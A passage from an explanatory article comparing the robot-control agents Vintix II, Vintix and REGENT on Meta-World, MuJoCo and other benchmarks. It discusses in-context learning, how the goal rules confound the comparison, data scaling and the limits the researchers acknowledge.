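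With demonstrations, the model matched the demonstrator on all 45 of these tasks. From an empty context, it scored 0 on five of them, including pushing a coffee cup and sweeping an object into a hole. It evidently had the skill for these five tasks but didn't find out what to do through trial and error. Vintix had scored between 0.91 and 1.01 on the same five from an empty context, although under the earlier rules for goals.

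In four domains (MuJoCo, Kinetix, ControlGym and MetaDrive), Vintix II performed nearly as well as the demonstrators in the first episode of its training tasks. These results provide little evidence about in-context improvement, because the model had almost no room to improve. The gradual gains in the other domains are better evidence.

### Comparison with a retrieval model

Sridhar, Dutta and colleagues (2024), in *REGENT*, took a different approach to new tasks. Their model keeps demonstrations in an external store and looks up the 19 recorded states most similar to the current one. A transformer reads these and suggests an action. The program then blends the suggestion with the action that the demonstrator took in the most similar state, which gets a weight of

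e^(−10d)

where d is the distance between the two states on a scale from 0 to 1. The weight is 0.90 at a distance of 0.01 and 0.37 at a distance of 0.1. REGENT therefore mostly copies the demonstrator in familiar situations and relies on its transformer in others.

Sridhar and colleagues also tested a program that chose actions without a neural network, by copying the action from the nearest recorded state. Copying alone matched or outperformed the leading generalist agents of the time.

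REGENT has 138.6 million weights and trained on 14.5 million steps, about a fiftieth of Vintix II's data. On the five new Meta-World tasks, with 25 demonstrations each, Vintix II averaged 8.2 points higher than REGENT but was less reliable, scoring 0 on picking from a bin and closing a box. The Vintix paper quotes REGENT scores of 0.67 and 0.93 on those two tasks, respectively, though REGENT probably had more than 25 demonstrations for them.

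On the Meta-World training tasks, Vintix II scored 3 points higher starting from an empty context than REGENT did with 100 demonstrations. The two again followed different rules for goals. Polubarov and colleagues consider their rules harder because Vintix II was trained on far fewer goal positions. But a goal that stays in place also makes earlier episodes more useful, because the model can reuse a position that worked before.

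Vintix had a larger lead over REGENT on the MuJoCo training tasks. The individual task scores average 0.94 for Vintix, 0.33 for REGENT and 0.74 for JAT, an open reproduction of Gato. The Vintix average excludes the episodes it took to reach its best level.

### Why the two models don't settle which target is better

Polubarov and colleagues credit the combination of DPT and flow matching for the improvement over Vintix. However, the training target, output method, model size and rules for Meta-World goals all changed at once, so their comparison can't separate the effects of these changes.

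More data is a less likely explanation for the 63-point gain in Meta-World. Both models trained on 45 tasks and 67 million steps in that domain, so the larger dataset added no robot-arm data. Data from other domains could still have helped, but buildings and roads have little in common with a robot arm.

The change in the goals may matter more than it seems. When goals could move between episodes, an earlier success didn't show where the next goal would be, so the context was less useful to Vintix. In Vintix II's training data, a demonstration with the same goal often showed where that goal was. Training on such data encourages a model more strongly to learn to copy from its context, whatever its training target.

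A fair test would train algorithm distillation on the same 209 tasks, with the same transformer and a flow-matching output. Algorithm distillation can also use the new dataset, which consists of noise-distilled histories. Other groups could run the comparison, because dunnolab's *Model Card for Vintix II* links to the data and code and offers the trained model under a permissive licence.

### Limits acknowledged by the researchers

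Performance is still worse without demonstrations than with them, and Polubarov and colleagues conclude that such models are good at using the information they have but limited in exploring for more. One likely reason is that an ideal DPT model, like a posterior sampler, only tries actions that would be best in some training task, and these may be useless in a new kind of task.

The Vintix II researchers also consider the dataset too small for the model. Each step is one token, so the model trained on about 0.76 distinct tokens per weight, while research on language models recommends around 20. Reaching that ratio would take about 18.6 billion steps, or 26 times the current dataset. It is unknown whether the same ratio suits models that control robots, and the researchers call for studies of this.

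Finally, Vintix II can't act in a domain whose observations or actions have a new format, because it has no trained input or output network for that format. In one held-out task, two robotic hands pass an object between them. No training task had the same format, so the researchers couldn't run the model on it and entered a score of 0.
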